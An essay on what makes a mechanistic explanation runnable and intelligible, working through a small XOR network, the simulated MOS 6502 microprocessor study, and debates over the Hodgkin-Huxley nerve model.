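# Runnable mechanistic explanations and the level of description needed to explain a neural network

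## What a mechanistic explanation is, and what it means to run one

A mechanistic explanation accounts for something a system does by naming the parts involved, stating what each part does, and showing how their arrangement produces the result. Biologists explain how cells make proteins this way, neuroscientists explain how nerve cells signal this way, and in recent years AI researchers have set out to do the same for artificial neural networks. Brains and artificial networks both have far too many parts for anyone to take in a complete description, so any explanation has to leave things out, and people disagree about how much.

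Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, propose a test for what a mechanistic explanation can leave out. They argue that a description can be abstract but must be detailed enough to be "runnable", meaning that someone can execute it like a program on new inputs and it will produce the behaviour being explained.

### A network small enough to read

An artificial neural network is a long calculation made of many copies of a short one, called a unit. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a constant (a weight), adds up the products and one further constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as a threshold, to the sum. The result is the unit's activation. Units are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. The first layer receives the data, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, and the last produces the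 answer. A training procedure sets the weights by small corrections until the answers fit a set of examples, so engineers can print out every number in a network and still not know how it does what it does.

Neuroscientists use nearly the same formula, with firing rates in place of activations, as a first approximation to a real neuron in the visual system. Cao and Yamins call that approximation provisional. They also point out that the nonlinear step is necessary because consecutive linear operations amount to a single linear operation, so a second layer would add nothing without it.

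Here is a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 (off) or 1 (on). Its task is to output 1 when exactly one of them is on. Write step(z) for the function that gives 1 when z is above zero and 0 otherwise. Then:

- h1 = step(x1 + x2 − 0.5)
- h2 = step(x1 + x2 − 1.5)
- y = step(h1 − h2 − 0.5)

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
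| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

No single unit of this kind could compute this function, which is why the network has two units in the middle. Suppose a single unit has weights a and b and constant c. To stay off when both inputs are off, it needs c ≤ 0. To come on for either input alone, it needs a + c > 0 and b + c > 0. Adding these two inequalities gives a + b + 2c > 0, so a + b + c > −c ≥ 0. The unit therefore comes on when both inputs are on, when it should stay off.

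### Sketches and full accounts

In the classic definition, from a 2000 paper by Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver, a mechanism consists of entities (parts, with properties such as location and structure) and activities (what the parts do to bring about change), organised so that they produce the phenomenon. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) applies this definition to artificial neural networks. The entities are units, connections, layers or larger groupings, and the activities are the operations they perform on numbers. Rabiza adds that single units are seldom useful parts in an explanation meant for people, because one unit's arithmetic reveals little about what it contributes to the whole network.

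In the small network, the units happen to make excellent parts, but their organisation matters too. If we keep all three units and swap the signs on the two connections into y, y computes step(h2 − h1 − 0.5). Since h2 never comes on without h1, the output is then 0 for every input.

*When mechanistic models explain* (Craver, 2006) places descriptions of mechanisms on a continuum, according to how much detail they include. At one end are mechanism sketches, which characterise some parts or activities and leave gaps. Some sketches mark the gaps with a black box or a question mark, but often a filler term such as "encode", "process" or "represent" hides them by naming a kind of activity without describing it. Craver warns that people can forget the term is a placeholder and think they have understood the mechanism. At the other end is the ideally complete description, which includes every relevant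 entity, activity and feature of organisation. Craver does not recommend this either, because it would be unwieldy for prediction and would tell a human reader almost nothing.

Craver treats a model's truth as separate from its completeness. A "how-possibly" model describes parts that could produce the behaviour, whether or not the system has them, while a "how-actually" model describes the parts that do produce it. In his example, two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers, but most people do not multiply that way. Even a complete description of the sticks would therefore not explain human arithmetic.

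Some explanations in AI research are also only sketches of a mechanism. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) complain that many studies treat an explanation as finished once they have located a component with a causal effect on the behaviour, without specifying how it works. Researchers also disagree about what "mechanistic interpretability" means. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) report in *Mechanistic?* that some reserve the term for work that identifies causal mechanisms inside a network, while others apply it to any inspection of a network's insides. A few require a complete causal path from input to output. The induction head, a component found in language models (networks that predict the next piece of a text), is a test case for this strict definition. Given the letters ABABA, it looks up what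 followed A earlier and so helps the model to predict B. This describes part of the mechanism, but it doesn't meet the strict definition because it leaves out how the model detects that the text repeats and how it gets from the looked-up letter to the prediction.

David Kaplan and Carl Craver turned the demand for a how-actually model into a rule for mathematical models, the model-to-mechanism mapping or 3M. Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, hold that a model explains a phenomenon, and does not merely redescribe it, only if it meets two conditions:

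- (a) its variables correspond to identifiable parts, activities and organisational features of the mechanism behind the phenomenon;
- (b) the dependencies it posits among those variables correspond to causal relations among the parts.

The logarithmic sticks fail both. Ptolemy's astronomy also fails both, because it uses circles to predict where a planet will appear in the sky, although no planet is attached to a circle.

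On its face, 3M requires correspondence but doesn't specify how much detail a model needs. According to Ross, who disputes their position in *Dynamical Models and Explanation*, Kaplan and Craver hold both that a model in neuroscience must satisfy 3M to explain anything and that it explains more as it includes more of the relevant detail. This second claim is mild if "relevant" covers only what makes a difference to the behaviour in question, but if it covers whatever a microscope can resolve in the working parts, then nearly every computational model of the brain is a poor explanation.

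### Two things called levels

Discussions of how much detail an explanation should include usually turn into discussions of "levels", a word with at least two largely unrelated meanings.

In his 1982 book *Vision*, David Marr set out three questions to ask about any system that processes information, which Boza reproduces in *Marr's Levels of Analysis*. The computational question is what the system computes and why that is the appropriate thing to compute. The algorithmic question is how the system represents its input and output, and what steps it takes to get from one to the other. The implementational question is how those steps are physically realised. For example, the small network could control the light on a staircase with a switch at each end. Its goal is to have the light on when exactly one switch is up, which is appropriate because flipping either switch then always changes the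 light. Its procedure is to check whether at least one switch is up, check whether both are, and turn the light on only if the first check passes and the second fails. A chip could carry out these steps, or a person with a pencil.

Levels of organisation, by contrast, relate wholes to their parts. Povich and Craver, in *Mechanistic Levels, Reduction, and Emergence*, place one thing at a lower level than another only if it is a component in the other's activity. A unit is at a lower level than the network in this sense, and the multiplications inside the unit are at a lower level than the unit. There is no single hierarchy of levels for all of nature. They think it makes no sense to ask in general whether a hippocampus (a structure in the brain) is at a higher or lower level than a horse, since neither is a component of the other. Marr's levels, on their reading, are three descriptions of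 the same whole.

Choosing a level of organisation therefore doesn't settle which of Marr's levels to use, or the reverse. All of Marr's questions apply to the unit h1 just as they do to the whole network. The unit computes whether at least one input is on, it does so by adding its inputs and comparing the sum with 0.5, and some piece of hardware carries that out. Similarly, someone who asks for "the algorithm" hasn't said whether they mean the algorithm of one unit, of the network, or of a larger machine that contains the network.

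A third usage adds to the confusion: people commonly call a network's later layers "higher", just as neuroscientists speak of higher visual areas. Povich and Craver note that those areas are stages along a causal path. A later area is downstream of an earlier one and does not contain it.

The argument over detail is about the level of description, meaning which variables to mention and which details to drop, rather than about Marr's questions or parts and wholes as such. Vilas and colleagues call this choice orthogonal to the other two. In the small network, the equations and the phrase "at least one but not both" describe the same units at the same level of organisation, but only the equations include the number 0.5.

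*On the role of theory and modeling in neuroscience* (Levenstein, Alvarez and colleagues, 2020) treats Marr's algorithmic level as an abstraction from the implementational one, which makes his scheme partly a scale of detail. Cao and Yamins object to this because they think Marr's terminology conflates two virtues, being abstract and being a short procedure whose steps make intuitive sense. A description of the implementation can also be abstract, and for some biological systems they doubt that a short, readable procedure exists. The staircase network has one because its task is small. Whether a network with millions of units has one is an empirical question, and someone who assumes that every abstract description must look like an algorithm has assumed the answer without investigating.

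### What running adds

Levenstein and colleagues describe two policies for choosing a level of description. One is to use the lowest level that the experimental evidence supports. This provides many details to check against observation, but it requires extensive calibration, and the result can be sensitive to a missing or badly set parameter. The other is to use the highest level that still accounts for the phenomenon, which leaves a few effective quantities that people can reason about and apply to other systems.

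Cao and Yamins lean towards higher-level descriptions, with a condition. They favour the least detailed description that still captures what is functionally relevant to the capacity in question and predicts the system's behaviour. Running a candidate model tests whether it meets this condition. They say a satisfactory model "runs successfully on novel instances of the same kind of input" as the real system receives, and produces the behaviour of interest. The usual diagram in a biology paper, boxes joined by arrows, may look complete without determining any output, and trying to run it reveals what is missing. Requiring a model to run can force modellers to keep many internal details, more than they would have guessed without trying to run it.

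An explanation can match all of a network's recorded outputs and still fail on a new input. Suppose an observer has recorded the small network's output for three of the four input combinations. The output was 0 with both inputs off and 1 with either input on alone. A list of these records gives the right output in all three cases, and so does the theory "OR", meaning that the output is 1 when at least one input is on. When both inputs are on, the list has no entry, and "OR" gives 1 while the network gives 0. Cao and Yamins require a runnable explanation to be right on new inputs too, because this rules out models that only restate existing data.

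Harder again is to have the internal states right as well. Consider a different network for the same task:

- g1 = step(x1 − x2 − 0.5)
- g2 = step(x2 − x1 − 0.5)
- y = step(g1 + g2 − 0.5)

In the rival, g1 comes on for "x1 without x2", g2 comes on for "x2 without x1", and the output is on if either of them is. The rival agrees with the original on all four inputs, but it is wrong as an account of how the original works. Their activations differ when both inputs are on, with h1 and h2 both at 1 but g1 and g2 both at 0. They also respond differently to intervention. With both inputs on, holding h2 at 0 changes the original's output from 0 to 1, while holding either g1 or g2 at 0 leaves the rival's output at 0.

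Running a model can show that its abstraction is wrong, but correct outputs, even on every possible input, cannot show that the target system contains the model's variables. This limits Cao and Yamins's claim that the accuracy of a model's output predictions tests both whether the abstraction is adequate and whether its variables are causally relevant. Their own example is protein folding. At the time of their paper, neural networks predicted a protein's folded shape from its genetic sequence better than other methods did, but nobody claims that the layers of such a network correspond to the physical process of folding. Cao and Yamins therefore keep a version of the 3M mapping alongside runnability. Their combined criteria, 3M++, also include a rule for matching one model to a population of individuals who differ.

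### Four descriptions of one network

*The weights.* The three equations run on every input and compute h1 and h2 along the way, so they meet all three demands, but only trivially, because they are the network. Levenstein and colleagues quote the remark that "the best material model for a cat is another, or preferably the same cat". A reader can understand a three-unit network from its equations in a minute or two, but the same kind of description of a network with billions of weights would still run without helping anyone understand it. Cao and Yamins ask separately that an explanation be intelligible, meaning that a person can manipulate it in thought.

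The description "OR but not AND" also runs. Given two inputs, a reader can check whether at least one is on and whether both are, then answer 1 if only the first check succeeds. If we match the first check to h1 and the second to h2, the description also gives the correct internal states on all four inputs. A reader can also use it to predict the effect of damage. Removing the AND should leave plain OR, which is how the network behaves when someone holds h2 at 0. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) bases an account of computation on causal abstraction, a theory of such matches between interventions on a simple model and on a detailed system. "OR but not AND" is shorter than the equations, and it is the only one of the four descriptions that most people could use to predict the effect of a change without pencil and paper.

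The *table of answers* keeps the inputs and the column for y, and drops the columns for h1 and h2. It runs by lookup and is right on all four possible inputs. Full coverage is easy here because the example is tiny. With twenty on/off inputs, a full table needs 1,048,576 rows, and nobody could compile one for inputs like photographs. A real table for such inputs would only record known cases, and would fail on new ones. Even a complete table contains nothing about the inside of the network. It fits the original network and the rival with g1 and g2 equally well, and it can't be used to work out what happens when a unit breaks.

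The statement "h1 matters" is true, and an ablation, which removes a component or fixes its activation at an uninformative value, can establish it. When h1 is held at 0, the output is 0 whatever the inputs. But the statement cannot be run, because it gives no way to get from inputs such as x1 = 0 and x2 = 1 to an output. Adding "h2 matters", which is also true, does not help, because the two units push the output in opposite directions and "matters" does not distinguish between them. Vilas and colleagues object when researchers present this kind of finding as the whole mechanism, though it is a respectable start to a sketch of one.

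Comparing the equations with "OR but not AND" also shows when a detail can be dropped. The threshold in h1 is 0.5, but any value from 0 up to just below 1 would give the same activations on these inputs, as would any value from 1 up to just below 2 for h2. Levenstein and colleagues call models of complex systems "sloppy" in this sense, because many of their parameters can vary without affecting what one observes at the larger scale. The logical description leaves out the thresholds and loses nothing, as long as the inputs are always 0 or 1.

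This changes when the inputs can take values between 0 and 1. The phrase "at least one is on" then needs a rule for whether an input of 0.7 counts as on, and the obvious rule, that anything above 0.5 is on, gives wrong answers. With both inputs at 0.7, it counts both as on and predicts 0. But the network adds the inputs before comparing them with the thresholds, and their sum of 1.4 is enough to turn on h1 but not h2, so the output is 1. A description that runs on the wider range of inputs has to mention the sum. The output is 1 when x1 + x2 is above 0.5 and no higher than 1.5. This description is still shorter than the equations, but it needs the two thresholds, which the logical version did not.

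## A microprocessor simulated transistor by transistor

The equations of the three-unit network were easy to understand because there were only three of them. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, worked with a description that can also be run but has thousands of parts. They simulated every transistor in an old computer chip and analysed the simulation with the methods neuroscientists use on brains. They wanted to test the popular belief in neuroscience that a shortage of data is the main obstacle to understanding the brain. The simulation gave them all the data they wanted, and they could check their conclusions against a design that engineers already understand.

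### The chip and its games

The chip was the MOS 6502. It and a close variant, the 6507, powered the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and the Atari video game console. A team called Visual6502 had stripped the casing off several chips with hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced the circuits from the photographs. This gave them a netlist, which records every transistor and the wires that join it to others. The netlist includes 3,510 transistors that act as switches. In each, the voltage on one terminal determines whether current can pass between the other two. The photographs didn't show another 1,018 transistors, which hold wires at a high voltage by default, so the team inferred them.

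Jonas and Kording used a simulator that computes the state of every transistor and wire over time, producing about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. They chose three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as "behaviours" and simulated ten seconds of each. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play the games, and nobody had reconstructed the joystick hardware, so the chip only started each game and drew its pictures.

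The netlist is runnable in Cao and Yamins's sense. It was derived from photographs of silicon, not from recordings of any game, so each game's code is a new input. The simulation produces the right images from that code.

### From switches to programs

Engineers usually think about a processor's thousands of switches in groups. Suppose two switches sit in a row between an output wire and ground, and another component keeps the voltage high unless the wire is connected to ground. The voltage drops only when both switches are on. If 1 stands for high voltage and 0 for low, and an input of 1 turns a switch on, the circuit outputs 0 when both inputs are 1, and outputs 1 otherwise. Engineers call this a NAND gate and draw it as a single symbol.

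A few gates can make an adder for one-digit binary numbers, with one output for the sum digit and another for the carry. The small network from the previous section does the same job, with y as the sum digit and h2 as the carry. Several of these adders make up most of a larger adder that works on whole bytes. The larger adder is part of the arithmetic logic unit, which does the chip's calculations. Registers are small stores that each hold one byte. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it into signals that turn other parts on or off, carries it out (by adding the contents of two registers, for example), and fetches the next one. The instruction set is the list of instructions the chip can carry out, and a program is a sequence of them.

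Newell (1980), in *The Knowledge Level*, a lecture published in a journal in 1982, explains what these descriptions have in common. Each level has a medium (voltages and currents for circuits, bits for logic, symbols for programs), components that process the medium, and rules for combining the components. Programmers can work without knowing about circuits, but engineers can define everything at one level in terms of the level below. Both meanings of "level" apply here, because an adder contains gates and a description in bits leaves out voltages.

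According to Newell, a complete description at the circuit, logic or program level determines what the system will do from a given starting state. All of these descriptions can therefore be run, but they differ in what a person can predict from them without a simulator.

| Description | Does it run? | What a person can predict with it |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors and wires | Yes | What one stuck switch does to the gate around it |
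| Logic gates | Yes | The output of an adder, working or broken |
| Registers and arithmetic unit | Yes | What each register will hold after the next step |
| Instructions and program | Yes | What the game will do next |
| Knowledge and goals | Only in part | The choices of a competent system |

The last row is Newell's own proposal. A description at the knowledge level includes only what an agent knows, what it wants and which actions it can take. We predict that the agent will select an action if it knows that the action will lead to one of its goals. Suppose the chip is running a good chess program. Someone who has never seen the code can predict that the program will take an undefended queen by working out what they would do if they wanted to win.

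The rule often gives no answer, which is why Newell calls the knowledge level radically incomplete. His example is the short story *The Lady, or the Tiger?*, in which a man must open one of two doors. One hides a tiger and the other a woman he will have to marry. The princess who loves him knows which is which and signals to him which door to open. A full list of what she knows and wants does not determine which door she picks. A knowledge-level description is easier to reason with than the netlist, but it runs less reliably.

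### Why the gates can ignore the voltages

The logic-level description of the chip leaves out nearly all the information about the voltage on each wire. When a gate's inputs change, its output takes a moment to move from one voltage to the other, and during that moment it is neither 0 nor 1. Designers use a clock signal to time the chip's steps. If the ticks are far enough apart, every output settles before another part uses it, so the logic-level description gives the right answer without including the voltages in between.

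Cao and Yamins point out that this guarantee holds only below a certain clock frequency. Above it, the circuit may no longer behave like the gates in the diagram. To describe it then, an engineer would have to bring the voltages back in or use a much more complicated logic. So "this is a NAND gate" is true only within a range of operating conditions, just as "OR but not AND" was true only for inputs of exactly 0 or 1. Cao and Yamins suggest a loose analogy with neurons, in which the cell's biophysics corresponds to the voltages and a firing-rate description corresponds to the logic.

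Newell makes the related point that an arbitrary electronic circuit has no logic-level description. The 6502 has one because its designers built it to have one. Even then, the description is an approximation, and a fault at a lower level can cause behaviour that nobody can explain in terms of bits.

### What the analyses returned

Jonas and Kording hoped that neuroscience methods would lead them from the simulation towards the engineers' descriptions, with their registers and adders. They started with the wiring in the part of the chip that holds three of the registers, using an algorithm that groups cells by their connections to sort the transistors into types. One type contained transistors that store information from one clock tick to the next, and another contained those that control the registers' access to a shared set of wires. These groups are real, but the chip has only one physical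 type of transistor, and the groups reflect a mixture of local and global circuitry. Jonas and Kording say that this analysis brought them nowhere near understanding how the processor works.

Next they damaged the chip by forcing each transistor permanently on, one at a time, and checked whether it still drew the first frame of each game. In 1,565 cases the damage made no difference, and in 1,560 all three games failed. Another 200 lesions stopped two of the games, and 186 stopped only one. (The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) The transistors implement simple functions, such as addition, that aren't specific to any game, but someone who knew nothing about computers might conclude from those 186 lesions that the chip contains Donkey Kong transistors.

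The NAND gate shows how damage can look specific to one game. With its first switch stuck on, the gate outputs the opposite of its second input. This is wrong for only one of the four input combinations, when the first input is 0 and the second is 1. A game that never produces that combination during startup will draw its first frame as usual, but one that does may crash.

A satirical essay about this kind of experiment inspired the study. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, Lazebnik (2002) imagines biologists trying to repair a broken radio with about a hundred components by pulling parts out of a large supply of identical working radios. One researcher finds a wire without which there is no music. The wire leads to a long metal object, which becomes the Most Important Component. A rival shows that some radios need a graphite object instead. They argue until someone finds the switch that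 determines which of the two the radio uses, and it becomes the Undoubtedly Most Important Component. All of these findings are correct, but they don't explain how a radio turns electromagnetic waves into sound.

Lazebnik adds that a complete catalogue of parts, connections and lesions would sometimes be enough for a repair, such as when a component has visibly burned out. It would help little if several adjustable components were out of tune, because tuning doesn't show in a part's appearance or connections. Similarly, swapping two signs in the small network left every unit and connection in place but made the output always 0.

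Jonas and Kording then recorded when each transistor switched from off to on. They treated each switch as a "spike", the electrical pulse of a neuron, and plotted how often each transistor spiked against the brightness of the pixel the chip had just drawn. Neuroscientists call this kind of plot a tuning curve, and they have learned much of what they know about the visual system from tuning curves. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness. The paper displays five of them, and the chip's design shows that none of the five has a direct role in setting a pixel's brightness. Jonas and Kording suspect that the tuning reflects differences between stages of the game.

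Correlations between transistors were also misleading. Most pairs in a sample of 64 transistors showed little or no correlation, which suggests that they operate independently, but a model that assumes independence failed badly at predicting how many would switch at the same time. Neuroscientists find the same combination in real neurons and often hope to learn from it how the neurons interact, but in the chip it results from very simple interactions.

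For a coarser view, they averaged the activity within regions of the chip, much as an electrode in the brain picks up the combined activity of many cells. Different regions had different rhythms, which closely resembled brain rhythms but were only by-products of the computation. They also applied Granger causality, which tests whether one signal's past helps predict another signal better than the second signal's past does alone. The test correctly showed that the registers influence the accumulator, a register used in arithmetic, and that the instruction decoder influences the chip's status bits. But in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the other registers, and in Donkey Kong it indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

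The last analysis applied dimensionality reduction to all 3,510 transistors at once, approximating their signals as combinations of a few underlying ones. Jonas and Kording chose six underlying signals because that number gave the most interpretable results, and compared them with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. One followed the chip's clock, another the clock's opposite phase, and a third the signal for switching between reading and writing memory. This is probably the best result in the paper, but it depended on the 25 known signals, and neuroscientists have no equivalent list for the brain. Knowing that a chip has a clock also does little to explain how it processes information.

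### Running without understanding

Simulating the netlist predicts how the chip will respond to any game or lesion, but reading it doesn't, because nobody can recognize an adder by looking at 3,510 transistors. The results of the analyses are short enough to read, but they can't be run, and nobody could use a tuning curve or a table of lesions to work out what the chip will do with a single instruction. Engineers have descriptions that are both runnable and readable, but none of the analyses produced one from the netlist.

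So people can have a description of a system that is complete enough to run and still not understand the system. The netlist alone establishes this. The analyses add some evidence that standard methods don't supply that understanding. This doesn't contradict Cao and Yamins, who also ask for intelligibility.

The microprocessor is a bigger problem for another test of understanding that Jonas and Kording mention, which says that someone understands a part of the brain once they can describe its inputs, outputs and the transformation between them accurately enough that a synthetic part could replace it. Someone who had never heard of addition could build a perfectly working replacement for the adder by copying its transistors from the netlist.

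The claim that the analyses failed rests on weaker evidence. Jonas and Kording judged the results themselves, against a design they already knew, and they applied each method more or less once. A research community would use early results to plan further experiments. For example, someone who saw a clock signal in the data might try stopping the clock. It's hard to say how much the community would learn from a few years of such experiments.

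### Could better experiments have found the adder?

Jonas and Kording accept that people should be sceptical about generalising from a chip to a brain. Neurons are noisy, come in hundreds of types, work in parallel and typically have far more inputs than a transistor does. But Jonas and Kording argue that many of the differences make the chip easier to analyse. It is small and deterministic, it has one type of transistor, and experimenters can do whatever they like to it. If a method fails on the chip, its users need some reason to expect it to work on something harder.

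Some methods, for example tuning curves, are arguably better suited to brains than to the chip, because neighbouring cells may have more closely related functions than neighbouring transistors. Jonas and Kording warn that this could be an illusion. The brain may also be harder to analyse in one respect, because the chip has a hierarchy of modules for the analyses to find, and Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* notes that nobody knows whether the brain has one.

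The objection that the lesions and behaviours were badly chosen seems stronger to me, and Jonas and Kording largely agree with it. Starting up a video game uses many of the chip's functions at once, and whether it draws the first frame is a crude measure. They say lesions would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation. For example, an experimenter who controlled the two inputs of the broken NAND gate would find that it fails for exactly one combination, and could work out which switch was stuck. They reply that neuroscientists have the same problem, because it is extremely difficult to find a behaviour that uses only one function of the brain. This is a fair defence of the comparison, but it means we learn less from the study about what lesions could reveal under better conditions.

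Better hypotheses would also have helped. Jonas and Kording say that if they had known to expect adders, they could have searched for them. They conclude that neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor, but would not with their current approaches. I think this is right, and it supports the main argument, because the netlist doesn't provide the idea of an adder. Lazebnik attributes the difference between biologists and engineers to language. Engineers, unlike biologists, have standard, quantitative diagrams in which they can recognise familiar modules, such as an amplifier, in a device they have never seen. In the brain, it is hard to know which modules to look for, and the number of possible models is enormous.

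Better methods of analysis are another possibility. Jonas and Kording proposed the chip as a test bed for them, and researchers have since used it as one. *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (2024), a survey, lists it among the data sets for testing methods that infer causes from observations. In *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, Wang and Kording (2022) first established which transistors affect which others by perturbing each distinct transistor and seeing what changed immediately afterwards. In one short stretch of activity, they found a causal link in only around 300 of some 36,000 pairs. They then trained a neural network to recognise causal pairs from unperturbed recordings of one half of the chip, and tested it on transistors in the other half. It did significantly better than Granger causality and other standard methods.

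This is progress on one of the problems in the original study, but the method required known causal links for training, which are much harder to obtain in a brain. It also works at the level of individual transistors, so even a perfect result would only list which transistors affect which others. Someone would still have to work out which of them form the adder.

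## A single nerve cell and a fly brain: how much biological detail is needed

A gate-level description of the 6502 can leave out most of what its voltages do because engineers designed the chip that way. Nobody designed nerve cells, so neuroscientists have to find out by experiment which details they can leave out. Much of the argument has concerned the model Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952. Modellers can now investigate the question on a much larger scale because microscopists have mapped the wiring of an entire fly brain.

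### The Hodgkin-Huxley equation

A nerve cell maintains a voltage across its outer membrane. If something pushes the voltage past a threshold, it shoots up and falls back within a few milliseconds. This pulse, called a spike or action potential, travels along the axon, the fibre that carries the cell's output. Hodgkin and Huxley studied it in the giant axon of the squid. They used the voltage clamp, a technique that, as *Two scientific perspectives on nerve signal propagation* explains, changes the voltage suddenly and then holds it constant. They recorded the currents that flowed at each voltage and built a model from them, with this equation for the voltage V:

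C dV/dt = −gNa m³h (V − ENa) − gK n⁴ (V − EK) − gL (V − EL) + I

C is the membrane's capacitance, which determines how fast a given current changes the voltage. The next three terms are currents of ions (charged atoms): sodium, potassium and a small constant leak. I is any current the experimenter injects. Each ion current follows Ohm's law (*A VO2 Neuristor Based on Microstrip Line Coupling*), so it equals a conductance multiplied by the difference between V and the ion's reversal voltage E, at which its current is zero. Each term therefore pulls V towards its own E, which is far above the resting voltage for sodium and slightly below it for potassium.

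The constants gNa, gK and gL are the maximum conductances. *CellExcite*, a paper on simulating such cells, calls the variables m, h and n gates. They range from 0 to 1 and set how much of the conductance is available. Each gate moves towards a target that depends on the voltage. For n, the rule is dn/dt = (n∞ − n)/τ, where n∞ is the target and τ is the time the gate takes to cover about two thirds of the distance to it.

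These rules are enough to produce a spike. An upward push to V quickly raises m. This lets sodium in, which raises V and so raises m further. Meanwhile h falls and n rises, but more slowly. The fall in h shuts off the sodium current and the rise in n lets potassium out, so V drops back. Until h and n have recovered, the cell is refractory, meaning that a second push has little or no effect.

*The Long Journey from Animal Electricity to the Discovery of Ion Channels* traces the powers in m³ and n⁴ to the shape of the recorded currents. After an upward jump in voltage, the currents started slowly and then sped up. When the voltage returned, they fell exponentially, and much faster than they had risen. Hodgkin and Huxley imagined charged particles inside the membrane. Ions could pass at a given spot only when several of these particles had moved into a permissive position, and they stopped passing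 if even one moved back.

If four particles move independently, and each is in position with probability n, all four are in position with probability n⁴. Suppose n rises from 0 toward 1 with time constant τ. Then n⁴ starts slowly. After half of τ, n is 0.39 but n⁴ is only 0.02, and after twice τ they are 0.86 and 0.56. When n falls back toward 0, it falls as e^(−t/τ), so n⁴ falls as e^(−4t/τ), which is also exponential but four times as fast.

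According to *The 70‐year search for the voltage‐sensing mechanism of ion channels*, the model accurately described the spike's time course, threshold, propagation and refractoriness. Cao and Yamins remark that the model matched the data because its makers built it from them. This is true of the currents measured under voltage clamp, which holds the voltage constant. But no spike can occur under the clamp, so the spike was a new case that the model described correctly.

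The particles in Hodgkin and Huxley's 1952 model were a guess. *Acoustic neuromodulation from a basic science prospective* credits the model with postulating ion channels, the proteins through which sodium and potassium cross the membrane. But according to *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist*, Hodgkin and Huxley's papers never mention channels, and their description did not commit to any underlying structure. Erwin Neher and Bert Sakmann confirmed that the channels exist in 1976, and Roderick MacKinnon's group crystallised a potassium channel in 1998.

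### Whether the equation explained the spike

In 1952, neuroscientists had a model they could run on new cases, but its central variables didn't correspond to any part that anyone had identified. Craver concluded in 2006 that it was not a full mechanistic explanation. He called the "activation" and "inactivation" of unknown particles fillers, meaning terms that name an activity without describing it. In his view, the model became an explanation when biologists learned what the gates were, even though the equation stayed the same.

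Arnon Levy disagreed in *What Was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?* (2013). He held that Hodgkin and Huxley had left out the molecular details deliberately, to describe the phenomenon at the relevant level. A sodium current is the combined movement of many ions at many spots on the membrane, and someone can describe this total correctly without knowing how any one spot works. Cao and Yamins, who side with Levy, report that he calls this "aggregative abstraction" and finds it throughout biology, for example when population geneticists track the spread of a gene variant without following each animal.

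Other philosophers defended abstraction on different grounds. In *Abstraction and the Organization of Mechanisms* (2013), Levy and William Bechtel argued that biologists often want to explain how a system's organisation produces its behaviour, and that a diagram of what influences what can do this, whatever the parts are made of. Mazviita Chirimuuta's *Minimal models and canonical neural computations* (2014) argued that minimal models, which leave out the implementation, can explain some things that detailed models can't. For example, some neurons divide their response by the total activity of their neighbours, and many brain areas implement this same computation in different ways. A minimal model can explain why the computation is so common by showing that it encodes information efficiently, whereas the details of how one area implements it don't apply to the others.

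In *One mechanism, many models* (2016), Eric Hochstein doubted that one model has to contain the whole explanation. Modellers make different idealisations for different purposes, and an explanation can be spread over several models that can't be merged. For the spike, this could mean using the 1952 equation to explain its time course and a molecular model to explain how a channel opens.

Much of this criticism targeted the view that more detail always improves a mechanistic explanation. Craver denies that he is committed to this view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*. In *Are More Details Better?* (2020), Craver and Kaplan hold that more *relevant* details are better, other things being equal.

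To say what counts as relevant, they first make the question more precise, since people usually ask why P happened rather than some alternative, P′. Their "Salmon-complete" mechanism for P rather than P′, named after the philosopher Wesley Salmon, is the set of all and only the factors constitutively relevant to that difference. A factor is constitutively relevant if it is part of how the mechanism works, unlike an earlier event that set the mechanism off.

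For example, to explain why the small network from the first section outputs 0 rather than 1 when both inputs are on, we have to mention h2 but not its exact threshold of 1.5, because 1.6 would give the same result. In the axon, the speed at which h falls helps explain why a spike lasts one millisecond rather than two. But the equation describes what *Thinking About the Nerve Impulse* calls a purely electrical pulse, so it can't explain why a firing axon also gives off heat.

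This reply brings the two sides close together. Levy can agree that the structure of a gate is irrelevant to many questions about the spike, and Craver and Kaplan can agree that answers to those questions may omit it. Craver and Kaplan still disagree with Chirimuuta, because they think generality and ease of use make an abstract model better but not more explanatory. It is also unclear where the list of relevant factors ends. The parts of a mechanism have parts of their own, which also make a difference, so the list might continue down to the atoms of each channel.

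Cao and Yamins suggest that running a model successfully validates "something like" its Salmon-completeness, because the modeller can't have discarded anything the behaviour depends on. This seems right about only half of the definition, since a successful run is evidence that the model includes enough, but not that everything in it is relevant.

### A deep network fitted to one neuron

A neuron in the cortex has branches that receive thousands of inputs. To model one, researchers divide it into many short compartments and give each its own version of the Hodgkin-Huxley equation, extended to include more kinds of ion channel. Cao and Yamins count such a model of the layer 5 pyramidal cell, a large cortical neuron, as a good mechanistic explanation. It runs, and its parts match the cell's. Under some conditions it is accurate enough that other researchers use it in place of the cell.

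David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London did this in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021). They fed the compartment model many input patterns and trained artificial networks to predict, from the same input, in which milliseconds the model would spike. They needed networks of five to eight layers. On test data, a seven-layer network scored about 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 means perfectly separating the milliseconds with a spike from those without.

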